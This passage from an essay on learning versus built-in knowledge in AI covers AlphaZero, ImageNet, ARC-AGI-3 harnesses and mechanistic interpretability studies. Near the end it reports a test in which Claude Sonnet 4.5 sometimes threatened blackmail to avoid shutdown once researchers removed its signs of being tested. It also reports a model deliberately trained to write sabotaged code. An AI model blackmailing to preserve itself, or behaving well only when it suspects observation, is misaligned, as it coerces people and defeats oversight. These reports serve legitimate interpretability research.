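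AlphaGo Master is a better test of human knowledge because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs. Silver and colleagues rated all the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Lee scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. Master, with the new design and algorithm but also the human knowledge, therefore rated 1,119 points above Lee, and Zero, without that knowledge, rated a further 327 points higher. The programs may also have had different amounts of training, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, human knowledge can't have been a serious obstacle, since Master contained it and beat the best professionals 60–0.

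Some of the knowledge the designers removed was correct and useful. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero, which had no input identifying them, learned about them only late in training.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so its network must have been much better at picking out the positions worth examining.

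The two programs did not have equal computing power. Each ran on the hardware it was designed for, which for AlphaZero included four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaZero's chess training took only nine hours but used 5,000 TPUs to generate games. Anyone attributing its victory to the absence of human chess knowledge would first have to rule out the effect of this computing power.

AlphaZero still contained some designed knowledge. It had the rules of each game, a grid representation of the board and a maximum game length. It also used a convolutional network, in which the same small detector scans every part of the board. This design suits Go, where a pattern of stones generally means the same thing wherever it occurs and a stone's neighbours matter most. Those assumptions are only partly true of chess, where pawns promote only at the far end and a queen can cross the whole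 board in one move, but AlphaZero succeeded at chess too.

AlphaZero's designers also removed correct knowledge about Go's symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, because it also played chess, which lacks these symmetries. In Silver and colleagues' 2017 experiments, AlphaZero still won 60 out of 100 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It had trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, so the extra games may have made up for the missing knowledge. If so, designers with enough computing power can leave out even a correct theory and still build a strong program.

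Stockfish's programmers later replaced their hand-written evaluation too, but kept their search. In 2017 Silver and colleagues had given a reason to doubt that this would work. A neural network makes occasional large mistakes, and alpha-beta search can pass the largest one up the tree, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many estimates, so their errors tend to cancel. Neural networks had also been too slow to compete with hand-written formulas. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small network that was fast enough for alpha-beta search, and in 2024 its programmers removed the last of the old evaluation. The program is very strong, but its designers can't explain how it evaluates a position in as much detail as they can explain how it searches. The shogi program Bonanza, which won the 2013 world computer championship, had already combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation whose weights came from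 training on expert games.

### ImageNet in 2012

In image recognition, designers contributed their knowledge of how to describe a picture. The ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each new photograph, and its error rate was the proportion of photographs for which all five were wrong.

According to the organisers' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), one of the runners-up in 2012 used a descriptor called SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch of an image. The program then calculated how the patches in a photograph differed from typical patches. People had designed this way of describing a photograph, but the classifier that used the description to choose a category was trained.

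The winning network, AlexNet, learned both steps. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton gave it the raw colour values and trained all 60 million of its weights together. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next team. The winning entry was trained on some additional images, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports an error rate of 16.4 per cent for a version that used only the competition's images.

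This result is strong evidence against hand-designed visual features, but it has little bearing on global theories of intelligence. SIFT's designer did not claim to know what intelligence is, and brightness changes do carry information about objects. SIFT's description of them was probably too simple and left out details that the classifier could have used. Besides better features, AlexNet had the advantage of many more adjustable weights and the graphics processors to train them.

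The competition's winning error rate then fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.57 per cent in 2015, when a network called ResNet did better than a trained person, who gets about 5 per cent wrong. More training images can't explain the improvement, because the competition kept using the same ones. The later networks had new architectures, which people designed, and needed more computing.

### Sutton and Brooks

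In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, concluded from such cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the cost of computing keeps falling. He argued that researchers usually work as if they will always have the computers they have now. Building in human knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program, and it often helps. But a few years later computers are much faster, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the program built on human knowledge. Sutton counted both search and learning as such methods, so he could cite Deep Blue as an example.

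On Sutton's view, even true knowledge may stop being worth the trouble of building in. This differs from the claim that symbolic designers had the wrong theory, and AlphaZero's success without having the symmetries of Go built in fits his explanation better. Sutton also objected to designers' theories as such. He described the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thought people should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries and build in only methods that can discover such things.

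The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the networks celebrated for learning to recognise images use convolution, which people designed on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Without convolution, a network would have to learn to recognise a dog separately in each position, which Brooks thought would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

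Brooks argued that deep learning still needed human ingenuity, but in different places. People still designed an architecture for each problem, chose how to train it and prepared huge sets of labelled examples. He also thought that some networks suffered from having too little built in. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed limit sign. Brooks argued that people would not make this mistake because they can see that the sign is red even when the light changes. He thought building this ability in would be no less honest than collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it.

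AlphaZero is a partial answer to Brooks, since it produced its own examples and used one architecture for three games. But it could produce those examples because the rules of a game supply an endless number of positions and an exact score. Nobody can generate labelled photographs of stop signs so simply. Brooks's argument was weaker when he called ever larger training runs an unsustainable way to make further progress. Companies have kept making them, with much better results, although he was right that few organisations could afford them.

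A commenter on Brooks's post agreed with both men. The commenter wrote that designers should build in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and that it is not obvious how to do this. AlexNet's convolution came close to this, but SIFT did not.

### Separating the causes

Designers who removed their own knowledge usually changed several other things at the same time. The comparisons therefore differ in what they can establish.

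| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human games or self-play | Design of the network | Source and number of games, and the goal of training |
| AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero | Network design and learning algorithm | Human games and hand-made inputs, and possibly the amount of training |
| AlphaZero or Stockfish 8 | Rules of chess and time per move | Evaluation, search, hardware and training |
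| AlexNet or the 2012 runner-up | Photographs, for the version without extra images | Features, number of weights and computing power |

Of these comparisons, the match between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero comes closest to testing whether designers' ideas did harm, and it suggests that they did a little. But no comparison in the table tests a false theory against no theory with everything else equal.

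There is better evidence that inductive bias mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on one fixed set of games, with the same objective, and gave each player five seconds a move. Two networks used the older convolutional design from AlphaGo Lee. The other two were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so information can also pass through unchanged. The residual design improved play by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions, instead of two separate ones, added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97 per cent of games. More data cannot explain either gain, because all four networks had the same data. The residual networks may have needed more computing to train, but they had no more time per move than the others.

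Silver and colleagues also tested the hand-written search by switching it off in the fully trained AlphaGo Zero, which then played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. The network's weights were unchanged, so the drop came from removing the search. The drop underestimates what the search contributed, because the network had also learned by imitating the search's choices.

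Computing power alone can't explain every result. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and AlphaGo Lee for several months, yet AlphaGo Zero won their match 100–0, using 4 TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A better training method and a better network made up for having much less hardware during the match. But self-play would have been useless without enough computing power to play millions of games.

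These experiments support the explanation that designers replaced the parts they could not write well, kept the parts they could, and had enough computing power to train the replacements. This accounts for all the results without appealing to the absence of a wrong global theory.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two harnesses

By 2026 connectionism's successes were no longer limited. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, then did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its *OpenAI's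 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels.

ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Even so, nobody wrote a theory of these games into Astra.

Astra's performance depended heavily on its harness, the ordinary software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it had written for itself. The Provider Adapter harness used two features that OpenAI had designed, one that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and one that compressed long conversations so that they would fit. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for the amount of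 reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but these come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 percentage points and reduced the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the second harness with reasoning set to none than in the first with reasoning at its maximum.

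The model mattered too. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW had at first compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but later corrected this because the two scores came from different harnesses.

OpenAI's engineers could explain the harness much as a symbolic designer would. A player that forgets its earlier reasoning has to work things out again, so keeping the reasoning should save effort and prevent mistakes. The results fit this explanation. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). However, the experiment changed both features together, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also does not show what the network does with the reasoning it gets back.

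Astra produced some symbolic components of its own. Its notes on the games used a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a further test, it could also run code. To tackle a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. A person can read these programs and work out what each part does.

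## Recovering explanations from trained networks

People can read the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote, but not the network that wrote them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned by studying its internals. They have come closest to doing this with small networks trained on a single mathematical task.

### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The transformer had a single layer with 512 hidden units, and it learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers without being given a method for adding them.

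The method it learned was to turn numbers into rotations. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is a turn of 30°, the same method would add 10 and 3 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine. The number 10 becomes 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 becomes 90°, or (0, 1).
2. Combine the two with the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.
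3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 30°. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The highest score wins.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would be only 3.2° apart and their scores would almost tie. The network therefore used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Adding 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle on one of them, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. Nanda and colleagues call these five numerators the key frequencies.

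A single circle can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. On the first circle, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But this wrong answer scores badly on two of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one totals 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found the method by noticing that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They then tested their account by replacing or removing parts of the network. The table gives the network's loss, a measure of error that is close to zero when the network gives the right answers with high confidence.

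| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove from the hidden layer the ten patterns that carry the key frequencies | 5.27 |

The last change made the network perform worse than one that gave every answer the same probability. Removing everything that was irrelevant according to the account slightly improved the network. The account had therefore correctly predicted which changes would harm it. The account still doesn't cover every unit, since the formulas fit 79 hidden units less well.

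The account also explained an apparently sudden change during training. The network soon memorised the pairs it had practised on but did badly on new ones until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. By measuring how much the key frequencies contributed at each stage, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, the same gradual shrinking of weights that made the family-tree network easier to read. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to illustrate how interpretability can explain how a network learns an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. However, Nanda and colleagues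 could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Different algorithms for the same sum

Networks trained on modular addition may use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. The transformer with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. The other, whose attention was fixed regardless of the input, used a method they call the Pizza.

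The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes their midpoint. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint is in the direction 15° clockwise from 12. Doubling this gives 30°, the angle for 1. Some pairs with the same sum, such as 6 and 7, have a midpoint in the opposite direction, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, and the network determines which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

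This method has a weakness that the Clock does not. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish them, although their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by leaving the second network with only one circle. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and fell to zero for particular differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza account predicted. Using several circles can compensate for this weakness, because pairs of inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. With three circles, the second network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while that of the first network, which used the Clock, was 100 per cent. A formula based on the Pizza also accounted for 99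 per cent of the variation in the second network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for one based on the Clock.

The architecture helps explain which method a network learned. The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes easy. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute. The designers had not intended this inductive bias. The second network also had three extra circles that gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy when used alone. Zhong and colleagues suspect these circles helped earlier in training and then became unnecessary, in which case they are leftovers like the bird recogniser's weight on laying eggs.

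Whether the two networks have the same explanation depends partly on how detailed the explanation is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm covers all such networks. This could be true even though the Clock and the Pizza fail on different inputs, but predicting those failures still requires the more detailed account.

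A network can also look inexplicable partly because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. When researchers took the analysis that had worked for addition and applied it to networks that multiply modulo a prime number, they found a confusing mixture of every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the analysis caused the confusion, because the network rewrites multiplication as addition, as people do with logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, they found a few clear frequencies, as in addition.

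### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

For addition, researchers knew enough mathematics to recognise the algorithm. Nobody has a comparable theory of good chess, so Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts instead. They chose concepts that people use to judge a position, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, and took many of them from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. For each concept, they tested at many points in training whether a weighted sum of the activity in one of AlphaZero's layers could reproduce the concept's value.

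Researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of the results, AlphaZero acquired these concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

AlphaZero's designers left these concepts out, but the network apparently learned many of them during training. The features that chess programmers had written by hand therefore seem to have been largely the right ones, though incomplete and perhaps badly combined. This is evidence against the idea that those programmers were following a false theory.

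But the study shows only that the information was present in the network, not that the network used it to choose moves. The cluster analysis of NETtalk had the same limitation. The study's method also finds only concepts that someone has already thought of, so it may miss the ones that made AlphaZero better than Stockfish.

### Features and circuits in language models

A language model performs far more tasks than either of these networks. Its individual units are hard to interpret because, like most of NETtalk's, they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so the patterns for different concepts have to overlap.

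In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first trained 30 million new components, called features, to imitate the model's hidden units. Only a few features were active at a time, so each often had a recognisable meaning, which the researchers worked out by reading passages of text that activated it.

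They then calculated, one prompt at a time, how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of others and affected the next word. They dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of a circuit made of features instead of units. Since the diagram describes the imitation, the researchers had to check it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

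For example, researchers gave Claude the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital city to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the ones for saying a capital, as expected if the diagram was right. Replacing the Texas features with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to Sacramento.

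The replacement is a good test because the two-step explanation predicted a particular new answer. But it does not show that the two-step route is the only one. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a memorised association at the same time.

In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under her ribs on the right and abnormal liver tests, and Claude had to suggest one other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the choice. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease, its second possibility. The researchers had found an intermediate conclusion, produced by training,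 of the kind that MYCIN's programmers had to write into their rules. This was a textbook case, however, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it does not justify trusting the model's medical answers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a precise calculation of its last digit. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found these two paths:

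- Some features respond to a number near 36 and another near 60. They activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Other features respond to a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the paths give 95. The second path works like a table of memorised facts. Unlike the table in Yudkowsky's arithmetic parable, it needs entries only for pairs of final digits and is just one part of the method.

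Claude described a different method. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop a method for producing the answers separately. MYCIN's replies to "WHY" were more reliable in this respect because they displayed the rule the program was actually using.

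The features for 6 and 9 were also active in some surprising places, such as a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. To predict the year of publication, Claude had to add 36 to a year ending in 9, and it correctly gave 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same component therefore contributed to quite different tasks. Lindsey and colleagues did not know how the model recognised that a journal reference called for addition.

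The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even for these they described only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. Their results show that some circuits exist, but not that a typical answer has an explanation of this kind.

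Other researchers can at least repeat the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in models whose weights are public. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found a very similar Dallas circuit in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also describes a system that groups and labels the features automatically, which should reduce the labour, although someone still has to check the labels.

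### A workspace that nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues tried to explain something broader than the answer to one prompt. They started from global workspace theory. According to this theory of the human brain, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all read.

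The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside Claude that made it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. J estimates how a small change in this layer usually affects the final one, from which the model chooses its words. Multiplying the current activity by J therefore gives a list of words that the activity tends to promote. The averaging matters because a pattern might promote a word in one text by accident. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

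Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of what the J-space does. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space during the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" as Claude processed four prompts about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed all four answers correctly, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so the four calculations must have used the same representation.

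The J-space was not involved in everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish, as before |

The researchers also removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The removed activity was less than a tenth of the total.

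These findings show that the J-space holds intermediate results where different parts of the network can use them. Soar's designers gave their program a working memory for much the same purpose. Nobody designed the J-space into Claude, and examining units one at a time could not have revealed it, because its patterns are spread across units that also do other work.

The resemblance to the brain is more debatable. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, called the finding a landmark. But *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which they wrote with colleagues, points out that the brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals back and forth, which has no close counterpart in Claude. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while people can usually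 hold three or four items in working memory. Later analysis reduced the difference, since many of the 25 belonged to the same few ideas. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Claude has experiences, and the functional account does not depend on whether it does.

Their method is approximate. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Anthropic was also studying its own model. In the commentary volume, Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on a public model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example.

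### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Critics of this research can point to an experiment in which the correct explanation was already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They could record the activity of all 3,510 transistors and repeat any experiment as often as they liked. They found many patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip was organised.

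In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a microprocessor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference, and for 1,560, it stopped all three games from starting. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, that only that game used. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might wrongly conclude that some of them were specifically for Donkey Kong.

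The successful interpretability studies did more than look for damage. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm and could substitute its formulas for most of the hidden units. Gurnee and colleagues predicted which new answer a replacement would produce. Finding that Donkey Kong stops working when a transistor is disabled yields no such prediction. This difference is a better reply to the objection than the fact that researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, because Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to the chip.

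The objection still applies to parts of the evidence. Deleting the J-space shows that multi-step reasoning depends on it, but many calculations might need something there for different reasons. Most of the evidence for what the J-space contributes therefore has to come from the swap experiments.

One way to meet the objection is to test a method on a network about which researchers already know something important. Anthropic's researchers did this with a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. Even when its answers to ordinary programming requests looked harmless, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which were absent from the J-space of an unmodified model. This is useful evidence that the method can detect a hidden tendency, but weaker evidence that it can recover an algorithm, because the researchers knew only what the model tended to do, not how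 it did it.

### More than one explanation

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits and many interpretations that fitted their tiny exclusive-or network perfectly. A language model is far too large for anyone to list the alternatives, so researchers who publish one circuit usually can't say how many others would fit equally well.

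The addition studies suggest a partial answer. The Clock and the Pizza both give correct sums, but they imply different things about a network's internals and about its mistakes once it has lost some of its circles, so Zhong and colleagues could choose between them. In the Pizza, the same small change to either input has the same effect on the output, while in the Clock the effects generally differ. On a measure of how closely these effects agree, where 100 per cent is perfect agreement, their Pizza network scored 99 per cent and their Clock network 33 per cent.

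A test of this kind can distinguish between two accounts only after someone has thought of both. Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza because a slightly different network did not fit that description. A third account that predicted all the same measurements as the Pizza would have gone unnoticed.

Two accounts of the Dallas circuit might both predict that replacing Texas with California will make the model answer Sacramento, but disagree about untested cases, such as how the model will answer a much longer question or one meant to deceive it.

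### Is the programme worth pursuing?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps, each with unsolved problems: splitting the network into components, describing what each component does, and checking the description. Methods for finding features leave part of the network's activity unexplained, and it is unclear whether features are the right components. A description based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly may be wrong about texts that activate it less. Researchers also lack agreed tests for telling a true description from one that only sounds plausible.

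Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this. They admit that their idea of a feature is still fuzzy and expect better methods to replace theirs. They also include a separate "error" term in each diagram for whatever their features fail to reproduce, which at least makes some of the gaps visible.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) go further, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, like weather or the brain, and that people may never be able to compress an enormous model into an explanation short enough to grasp. They point to years of work with few practical results. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components one large model used to answer multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they changed the letters that labelled the answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott would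 put more effort into working from the top down, by studying and learning to control high-level patterns of activity that represent ideas such as honesty.

The argument from size is only partly convincing, because a good explanation can leave out a great deal. When Nanda and colleagues discarded 95 per cent of the frequencies, the network improved. Explaining how Claude uses a fact about Texas does not require listing every other fact it has stored. But nobody knows how much of a language model's ability comes from a few reusable mechanisms and how much from millions of special cases. If most of it comes from special cases, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no short explanation exists.

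Their complaint about results was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed patterns like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on signs that the situation was a test, and nobody could have learned this from its answers alone.

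However, this success does not clearly vindicate the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised. The J-space consists of high-level patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for it with a theory of the whole system in mind. In that respect, their work resembles what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

Lindsey and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They argue that working from the bottom up can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to test. For example, they expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, but found that it can plan them ahead. When it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "habit". They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always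 write this way.

### One behaviour or a general ability

Nanda and colleagues studied a network that could only add two numbers, and their explanation covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues explained how Claude got from one prompt to one answer. They recorded where the model's attention went on that prompt and treated it as fixed, so their diagram doesn't show how the model directed its attention. Both the attention and the diagram would be different for another prompt.

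A collection of such diagrams would not by itself explain an ability. Even with one for every two-digit sum, researchers would need to show that the same components were at work in all of them, and how the model selects those components when a problem implicitly requires addition. The journal example provides some evidence that the components are shared, but none about how the model selects them.

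The workspace study comes closest to explaining a general ability, since its account applies to questions about spiders, countries and languages. It explains how the result of one step becomes available to the next, but not how the network works out that a spider has eight legs or why it takes the steps of a problem in a useful order. The designers of the General Problem Solver could explain how their program chose its next step, at least for problems that someone had prepared for it. No one has yet explained as completely how a language model makes that choice.
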